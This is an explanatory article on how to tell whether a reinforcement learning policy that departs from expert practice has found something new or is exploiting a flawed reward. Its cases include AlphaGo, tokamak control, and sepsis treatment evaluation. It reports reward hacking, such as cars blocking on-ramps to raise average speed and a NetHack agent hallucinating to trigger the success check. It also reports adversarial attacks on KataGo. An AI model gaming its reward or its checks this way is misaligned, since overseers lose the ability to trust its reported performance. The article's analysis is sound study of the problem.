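# When a learned policy disagrees with cautious experts: telling insight from reward misspecification

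## What can explain a learned policy's departure from expert practice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Researchers have used it to play Go and poker, steer balloons through the atmosphere, control fusion experiments and propose treatments for hospital patients. These systems sometimes act as no experienced person would, yet are estimated to achieve better results in the long run. This makes the decision hard for an overseer, the person or body that decides whether to put such a system into use. The odd behaviour may be a discovery, or it may come from a score that leaves out something the experts protect or from an error in estimating how well the system would do.

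### The basic terms

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation; for this robot, it is a list of rooms. The *reward* is the number that training tries to maximise, perhaps 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of action, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4. When outcomes depend on chance, designers compare policies by their average, or expected, return.

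Many systems give less weight to later rewards. The designer picks a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If cleaning the attic earns 1, cleaning the kitchen earns 3, and γ is 0.9, then cleaning the attic first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and cleaning the kitchen first is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, and that policy may include an action that looks foolish by itself because it earns a poor reward now but leads to a larger one later.

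The *expert policy* is what competent people do in the same situations, and it is the baseline for comparison. In this example, the expert is a good housekeeper. The *true objective* is what the people responsible actually want. Householders want clean rooms, but they also want the vase left standing and the mugs in the right cupboard, whether or not anyone has written that down. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and the reward in a working system is nearly always a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible. It could earn that reward by pushing things under the tables. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch of this kind between the reward and the true objective. It can happen even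 when designers are careful, because the true objective may occur too rarely to learn from or be too hard to put into a formula.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that serves the true objective badly. Researchers had been collecting examples for years when Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. It concerns two reward functions, say the true one and a proxy, and a set of policies. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

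J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′),

where J stands for expected return. Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy score and makes matters worse.

Suppose the three rooms matter equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the householder would get two clean rooms instead of one. This reversal makes the pair of reward functions, proxy and true, hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the eight possible lists of rooms to clean.

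That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom on six days out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

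Almost any proxy a designer would use is hackable by this standard, so an overseer learns little about a particular policy from knowing that its proxy is hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, called the standard too restrictive and proposed comparing the policy with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour. In their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

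In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is short commutes for everyone, and the proxy is average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, a negative number based on total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under a standard model of human driving to −57,380. Training directly on commuting time raised it to −930. In the same simulator, then, departing from human practice led to better or worse results depending on the reward used in training.

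Human practice is also a fairer standard than perfection. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that a policy can fall well short of the best possible one and still do good. They distinguish benefit from harm by comparing the policy's results with what would happen if nobody deployed the system. When the system would replace or advise practitioners, that usually means comparing it with what they already do.

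### The rival explanations

The experts may be mistaken. Before 2017, top poker players seldom bet much more than the money already in the pot. Libratus, a program built by a team under Noam Brown, would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalled that strong players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. Libratus beat the professionals by a wide margin, and large "overbets" have since become much more popular at high stakes. Since the point of the game is to win money, it is hard to argue that the program won by the wrong measure.

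In other cases the reward omits or distorts something the experts protect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' division of these faults into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. For example, if the kitchen is worth 3 and the other rooms 1 and 1.5, a reward that counts all rooms equally ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. An ontological error replaces the thing wanted with a different quantity, as when average speed replaced commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period, for instance by scoring the robot only on the rooms with a camera.

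A policy can also depart from expert practice because the system predicts future reward badly. This can happen even when the reward is right, and rewriting the reward will not fix it. The risk is greatest when a system learns from records of other people's decisions and cannot test actions itself. Its *critic*, the part that predicts future reward, must then estimate the value of actions that hardly appear in the records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes policies that choose such actions only because the critic extrapolates badly. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this problem separately from the one they study, since sparse data and a misspecified reward are different faults.

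Flaws in the environment or the scoring software produce some of the strangest behaviour. In one experiment with the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The scoring code recorded a success 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented, but when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it stayed on the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters take on random appearances. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the code counted this as reaching the character. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a badly constrained environment, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together define the task.

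Finally, the policy and the experts may have different information or accept different amounts of risk. A controller may read dozens of sensors thousands of times a second, while a nurse at the bedside may notice something that never enters the record. Attitudes to risk differed in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, as a naval power with a weak western border, and relied on France not to attack. This worked very well in practice. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that experienced players would raise their average by copying it, but he still will not play the full opening for fear of throwing away a game that was otherwise going well. Dharna and colleagues take this as typical, saying that reinforcement learning favours a high average while human experts keep a margin against bad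 outcomes. Whether the experts are too cautious depends on the true objective. A policy that returns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has a better average than one that always returns 4, but a patient might reasonably choose the second.

### Splitting an estimated advantage

A little algebra helps to keep these explanations apart. Put all returns on one scale, so that a point of proxy return and a point of true return are worth the same. Let Δ mean the learned policy's return minus the expert policy's return. Δ_est is the advantage that someone has calculated, Δ_proxy is the advantage that the learned policy would really earn on the reward, and Δ_true is its advantage by the true objective. Then

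Δ_est = Δ_true + (Δ_proxy − Δ_true) + (Δ_est − Δ_proxy).

The identity always holds because the added terms cancel. Δ_proxy − Δ_true is the *reward error*, and Δ_est − Δ_proxy is the *estimation error*.

Suppose the developers expect a policy to earn 12 points where experts earn 7, an estimated advantage of 5. If the policy does earn 12 points but causes damage worth 6 that the reward ignores, the true advantage is −1 and the reward error is 6. If instead the reward is sound but the policy would earn only 6 points, the estimated advantage is still 5 and the true advantage is still −1, but the whole discrepancy is estimation error.

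| What has happened | Estimated advantage | True advantage | Reward error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts missed something | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The reward ignores some damage | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| The calculation is wrong | 5 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Some of each | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An overseer usually starts with only the estimated figure. Measuring the reward better reduces the estimation error but not the reward error, so even a flawless trial can confirm a high return on a worthless proxy. Both errors tend to be positive in the policies that reach an overseer, because training selects for high calculated return, and positive errors raise that return just as merit does. A policy with a reward error can still be better than the experts, as in the mixed case above, where it beats them by 2.

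The remaining explanations fit the same terms once someone has specified the true objective. A simulator bug that yields points unavailable in the real world is an estimation error. Scoring software that rewards the wrong thing in actual use, as in NetHack, creates a reward error, and so does an average that ignores a risk people care about. A policy can have a true advantage because it has information the experts lack. The estimate can be wrong when the experts saw something missing from the records, since the calculation may credit an action with results that came from what they saw.

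A departure is harder to explain when nobody can follow what the policy is doing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a training method that keeps agents to plans their overseers understand, considers incomprehensible strategies when the reward might be misspecified. Such a strategy could be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that was scored wrongly because it lies outside the range of behaviour in which the reward was reliable. The paper warns that humans may not notice they are in this position, and may be unable to tell which case it is if they do. It adds that AlphaGo's famous move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Strangeness alone cannot show which case applies, because a proxy reward is least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour, and anything the experts have overlooked is likely to be unfamiliar too.

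### The tokamak coils

The same action can also reflect both a discovery and a misspecified reward, as happened in a fusion experiment at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a very hot and electrically charged gas, away from the walls. The center's tokamak has 19 control coils. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) explains that engineers traditionally begin by choosing which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's height or its current. They then tune a separate feedback loop for each quantity.

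In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these loops with a single neural network, trained in a simulator, that set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched its targets for position, current and shape, with a large penalty if a run crossed certain limits, such as those on coil current. Beyond that, the team wanted the reward "minimally specified", to give the algorithm as much freedom as possible in how it met the targets.

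Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, described one result of that freedom in a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. The physicists had spent years perfecting their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could do the job. Then an agent held a plasma stable for two seconds using coils intended for another purpose, but this put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Because of that strain, a human engineer would never have used the coils this way, but the controller had no information about the risk. The physicists agreed that it had found a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared the machine would eventually break. The team removed the auxiliary coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and the new agent controlled the plasma without the strain.

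The story rests on one participant's recollection, and Riedmiller gives no figure for the strain, so it is hard to say how close the machine came to damage. The physicists' two reactions are still consistent. The controller had found a way to hold a plasma steady that was new to them, but its reward left out wear on the equipment, which matters when running a tokamak. With invented numbers, if the new use of the coils added 5 points for stability and the strain subtracted 8, the estimated advantage of 5 would be the sum of a true advantage of −3 and a reward error of 8. The estimation error is zero, since the strategy worked on the real machine as predicted.

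A penalty for breaking the machine might not have helped much. Degrave and colleagues' controllers used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A reward a tenth of a second (1,000 steps) ahead therefore has a weight of about 0.00004, so a penalty for a breakdown weeks later would have had virtually no effect on training. The penalty would have had to apply at the moment of strain, so someone would first have had to think of measuring the strain. Removing the coils was simpler, and the team could do it because the physicists knew exactly what they objected to.

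## How did anyone know that AlphaGo's strange moves were good?

The fusion physicists could say what their reward had left out. In the board game Go, the reward can match the true objective exactly, because the aim is to win and the rules determine who has won. When it does, a strange move is either good or a miscalculation. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to control more of the board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four. One of its moves in the second game looked like a blunder to the professionals watching, but Go players now regard it as a discovery.

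### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The team improved some details before the match with Lee, but Nielsen notes in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that the broad principles stayed the same.

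The team first trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. The network gives a probability for every legal move, so it is in effect a model of the expert policy. The team then trained a copy to win more often by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. The team then took another 30 million positions from the improved copy's games against itself, each from a different game, and used them to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position.

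During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It works down the tree again and again, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Here P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average result of those tries. The constant c sets the weight of P, the network's prediction of human play. The search evaluates each new position with the value network and also plays the game out quickly to the end with a cruder policy. The strongest version gave the two results equal weight. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

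Some invented numbers show how the search can override the human prediction. Suppose that c is 1, a conventional move has P = 0.3 and an average result of 0.50, and an odd move has P = 0.0001 and an average result of 0.55. After one try each, the conventional move is ahead by 0.65 to 0.55. After 99 tries each, its bonus has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.003, and the odd move is ahead by 0.55 to 0.503. The human prediction mostly determines which moves the search tries first, and the calculated results matter more as the search continues. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

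### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver of DeepMind said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from a very young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take more territory along the side. According to Google's account of the match, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000, a figure that presumably came from the policy network.

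Silver recalled that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake when Move 37 was played. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game briefly stopped talking, and the group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high calculated value to overcome its low prior probability (P). Since the quick play-outs also used a policy trained on human games, Bailey concludes that the high value came from the value network, and so from self-play. A second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have tried such moves or learned their value.

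AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right position to win. Both facts are weak evidence that the move was good. Suppose the conventional alternative gave AlphaGo a 50 percent chance of winning and move 37 raised it to 55 percent. A win would be only 1.1 times as likely after move 37 as after the alternative. If move 37 had been a mistake that lowered the chance to 45 percent, AlphaGo would still have won nearly half the time. Many stones also turn out to be useful in a long game, whatever the reason for playing them.

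Go allows a much better test, because anyone with a strong program can set up the same position and play it out repeatedly. When the chances of winning are near 50 percent, it takes about 800 games with each move before a gap of five percentage points in win rate equals two standard errors. Computers can easily play that many games, and the losses hurt nobody. The result applies to players who can follow up the move as well as the programs do, so it may not hold for an amateur who copies the move.

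Later Go programs can also evaluate the move by searching from the same position. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learned by playing against itself. It beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same move. This is better evidence than the win because it concerns the move itself. It isn't fully independent, though, because KataGo's training method descends from AlphaGo's, so the two programs could share a mistake.

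### What the professionals adopted

Professional players provided a different kind of evidence when they began to use AlphaGo's ideas in their own games. A well-known example is the early *3-3 invasion*, in which a player enters an opponent's corner at the point where the third lines from the two edges cross. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the invader secures the corner, but the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Players had therefore long considered the invasion unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which made its corner a little less secure but gave the opponent only moderate influence.

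By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had also used AlphaGo's variation of a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword, and won. Professionals who play these moves risk their own results against opponents who are trying to refute them. Some of the early adoption may have been fashion. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told Baker and Fan that everyone was now trying to play in a style nobody had tried before. But players would probably have dropped moves that kept losing games, and Silver said that professionals went on to study the corner sequences of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, and made them the new norm. Researchers have since measured an improvement in human play.

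### Slack moves and a real mistake

AlphaGo also played moves that seemed to give up points needlessly when it was ahead. It was rewarded only for winning, so a win by half a point counted +1, the same as a win by 20 points. AlphaGo would therefore prefer a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point to one with a 97 percent chance of winning by 20. People, including experts, usually judge a move partly by how many points it gains, which is a good proxy for winning in most positions but a poor one when a player is far ahead.

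Giving up points like this would be a fault if people also cared about the winning margin. In an online discussion titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one participant called AlphaGo's habit of losing points late in the game annoying. Another explained that KataGo, which many people use for practice and analysis, maximises roughly the chance of winning plus a small bonus for the score. KataGo therefore gives up points less readily.

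A slack move is harmless only if the program is winning. In game 4 AlphaGo led until Lee's move 78, which many professionals called the "divine move". Google put its chance of being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo answered it badly and lost, perhaps because its search gives little attention to replies with a very low P. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and that the new version kept its advantage after move 78. AlphaGo had the same reward in games 2 and 4, so its bad moves in game 4 were due to estimation error. A spectator who had learned from move 37 in game 2 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong in game 4.

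### The attack that turned on a scoring rule

Lee found AlphaGo's weakness during a game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, the *adversary*, that was used to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play well in general. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see or change the network's internal numbers. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

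An early adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo, but only when KataGo played without search. KataGo without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary took one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. KataGo would have won easily if its games had been scored this way. The researchers instead used Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the game without this agreement. Uncaptured stones stay on the board, and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player, so the adversary got points for its corner while KataGo got none for most of its territory.

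Many Go players were unimpressed. In a forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), one wrote that the researchers had only beaten the server or the ruleset. Others suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules, since its version of Tromp-Taylor did not require players to capture dead stones inside completely secure territory. But KataGo's territory in these games was not secure in that strict sense, so it would have lost under its training rules too. One critic withdrew this objection. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass earlier against human opponents. With a small amount of search, KataGo played on because the search showed that passing would lose.

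The two sides had different ideas of the true objective. KataGo miscalculated under the rules it was set to follow, but under the rules people use, it had a winning position and no need to play on. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, concedes that KataGo's high estimate of its chances was right "in a way". So even in Go, people have to agree on the scoring rules before they can say whether a move was a mistake.

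### A weakness that did not depend on the rules

Wang and colleagues next stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The old adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which is an ordinary win under any rules.

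The new adversary beat KataGo in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits*, or steps of search, per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it otherwise plays Go poorly.

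For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

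Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group can survive, a player has to count the empty points next to it. Wu suspects that the network learned a shortcut that passes these counts from stone to stone. The shortcut would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method for rings.

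In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as starting points for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer won against a version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new adversaries beat all three. The first was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo and an adversary against each other. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

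| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
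| Nine rounds of training | ring, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The ring attacks differ in the size and surroundings of the ring, but people find all of them about equally easy to handle. The defences did help, and the newly trained adversary in the table almost stopped winning when the defended program searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program against any one fixed attack took little compute. But protection against one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to the next.

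The vision transformer's failure suggests that KataGo's type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. When a program plays only against copies of itself, its opponents have the same weakness and don't exploit the mistake, so the program has little chance to learn from it.

### What a high average says about one move

People had used KataGo since 2019, and professionals had trained with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A good record can easily hide such a flaw. If a certain kind of position arises in one game out of 10,000, losing all of those games lowers a program's overall win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

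Superhuman average strength is therefore a good reason to take an odd move seriously when the position resembles those in which the program built its record. Move 37 came in a normal game, against an opponent who knew of no flaw in AlphaGo to exploit, and a stronger engine later chose it too. Average strength is much weaker evidence in rare positions, or in those an opponent has deliberately set up. Consulting several engines may not help either, because they may share a weakness. The ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, although any decent amateur could beat it.

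An overseer who doubts a move can learn more by playing out the position many times, including against an opponent trained to punish that move. If the position contains a large ring of stones, an amateur who sees that the ring is about to be captured is a better guide than KataGo's estimate of a 99 percent chance of winning.

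## What did the AI Clinician recommend, and why was its advantage disputed?

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Its developers estimated its performance from records of what doctors had already done, because a patient's illness can't be replayed like a position in Go to test a doubtful decision, and letting an untried program choose doses for hundreds of patients could kill some of them. They estimated that the program would do far better than the doctors. Critics objected that the estimation method was unreliable and that the reward left out things doctors watch for good reason.

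Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an abnormal reaction to an infection. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs run short of oxygen. Doctors respond with *intravenous fluids*, usually a salt solution dripped into a vein, and in more severe cases with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They usually aim to keep average arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more. Both treatments can do harm, since surplus fluid collects in the tissues and too much vasopressor can cause lasting damage. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, so the expert policy varies a lot between doctors, and a program might find a better one.

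### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe a policy learned entirely from hospital records. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis. The team divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, and the program treated each group as one possible patient *state*.

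Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. The lowest level was a dose of zero, and each of the others covered a quarter of the non-zero doses that doctors had given. The only reward came at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one.

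The team then counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. From these counts they could calculate the expected return of action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)].

Here T is the chance of moving to state s′, R is the reward on arrival, V is the expected return from there on, and the sum runs over all states s′. *Policy iteration* starts with a random policy, calculates V for every state, then assigns each state the action with the highest Q. These last two steps repeat until no action changes.

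The result depends heavily on the counts. Suppose doctors gave dose A 100 times in some state, after which 80 patients moved to a state worth 60 and 20 moved to a state worth −20. The Q for A is then 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20), or about 43.6. If doctors gave dose B only five times and all five patients moved to the better state, the Q for B is 59.4 and policy iteration picks B. But if B were only as good as A, all five patients would still move to the better state about a third of the time. The team limited this problem by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

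The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of the model from different random samples of the records. They scored each policy on patients outside its training sample, using the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval as a cautious estimate of its performance, and kept the policy with the highest score. Picking the best of 500 favours policies whose estimates are high by chance, so it was important to test the chosen policy on other data.

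### More vasopressor, less fluid

The second database, from the medical-device company Philips, supplied 79,073 admissions to 128 US hospitals. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave. The doctors gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the policy recommended them 30 percent of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctors' dose was lower 75 percent of the time. The doctors gave more fluid than the policy recommended about as often as they gave less.

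Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100. They also found that patients died least often when their doses were close to those the AI recommended. In the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton went further, reporting that the system had matched or improved on the doctors' decision 98 percent of the time.

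A rough calculation shows that the claimed advantage was large enough to justify close scrutiny of the estimate. In the second database 16.4 percent of patients died in hospital, so without discounting the doctors would score 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. Their score was 56.9, so discounting removed about 15 percent. If it removed the same share from the AI policy's score, a policy under which everyone survived would get about 85, and the estimate of 84.5 would mean almost no deaths. If discounting removed nothing from the AI policy's score, the estimate would mean a death rate of about 8 percent. Even this would halve the number of deaths, in a disease where, according to the 2018 study, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

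### Weighted importance sampling

The estimate came from a method of off-policy evaluation called *weighted importance sampling*. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and averages their results. Each patient's record gets a weight

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doc(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_doc(a₂ | s₂)] × …,

with one factor for each step. The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient actually received. The bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it, which researchers have to estimate from the same records. If G is each patient's return, the estimated value of the new policy is

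V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

An invented example has ten patients, two treatment decisions for each, and no discounting. Seven patients survive, so the doctors' average return is 40. The new policy always picks one particular dose in each state. For patients 1 and 2, doctors choose that dose half the time at both steps, so each patient's weight is (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.5) = 4. For patient 3, they choose it half the time at the first step and always at the second, so the weight is 2. The other seven patients each received at least one dose that the new policy would never give, which adds a factor of zero and makes their weights zero.

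| Patients | Steps where the doctor's dose matched the new policy | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | both | 4 each | +100 each |
| 3 | both | 2 | −100 |
| 4 and 5 | first only | 0 | +100 each |
| 6 | first only | 0 | −100 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | neither | 0 | +100 each |
| 10 | neither | 0 | −100 |

The estimated value is (400 + 400 − 200) / 10 = 60, which is better than the doctors' 40. But the estimate depends on only three patients, so a single death is enough to reverse the comparison. If patient 2 had died, the estimate would have been (400 − 400 − 200) / 10 = −20.

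To keep mismatched records from dropping out, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the calculation. It took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and split the remaining 1 percent among the other 24 actions. A single mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common dose would. Researchers still use this technique, for example in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

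### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* measures how many records really contribute to such an estimate. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses the standard formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal weights give 10. The weights in the table give 10² / (4² + 4² + 2²), or about 2.8.

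Long stays make the problem worse because each step gives the doctor another chance to depart from the policy. If doctors follow the policy at 80 percent of steps, independently each time, a four-step record matches completely 41 percent of the time and a 13-step record only 5 percent of the time. The patients who remain are therefore mostly those with short stays.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this on their own policy, learned from MIMIC-III with the same 4-hour steps, 25 actions and 750 states. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had records with non-zero weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had non-zero weight. The learned policy scored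 higher than the doctors under one estimation method, but not under another applied to the same records.

These figures do not describe the AI Clinician itself, although three of its authors also worked on the 2018 evaluation paper. If the same fraction of records counted in the second database, the estimate would have rested on about 500 of the 79,073 patients. That many patients would reduce the role of luck, but those with short stays would be no more typical than in a smaller database. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), including the same three authors, conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. It is less suited to discovering new treatments, because the further a policy departs from what doctors did, the fewer records there are to check it against.

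Later studies ran into the same difficulty. Sun and Tang set the reward at 100 for survival and 0 for death, and found that estimates came close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small, then fell as it grew. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided using such weights to train their sepsis program, partly because a few records can dominate them. Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment with only two decisions per patient, reports an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21 percent of its 44,894 patients.

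### Confounding by severity

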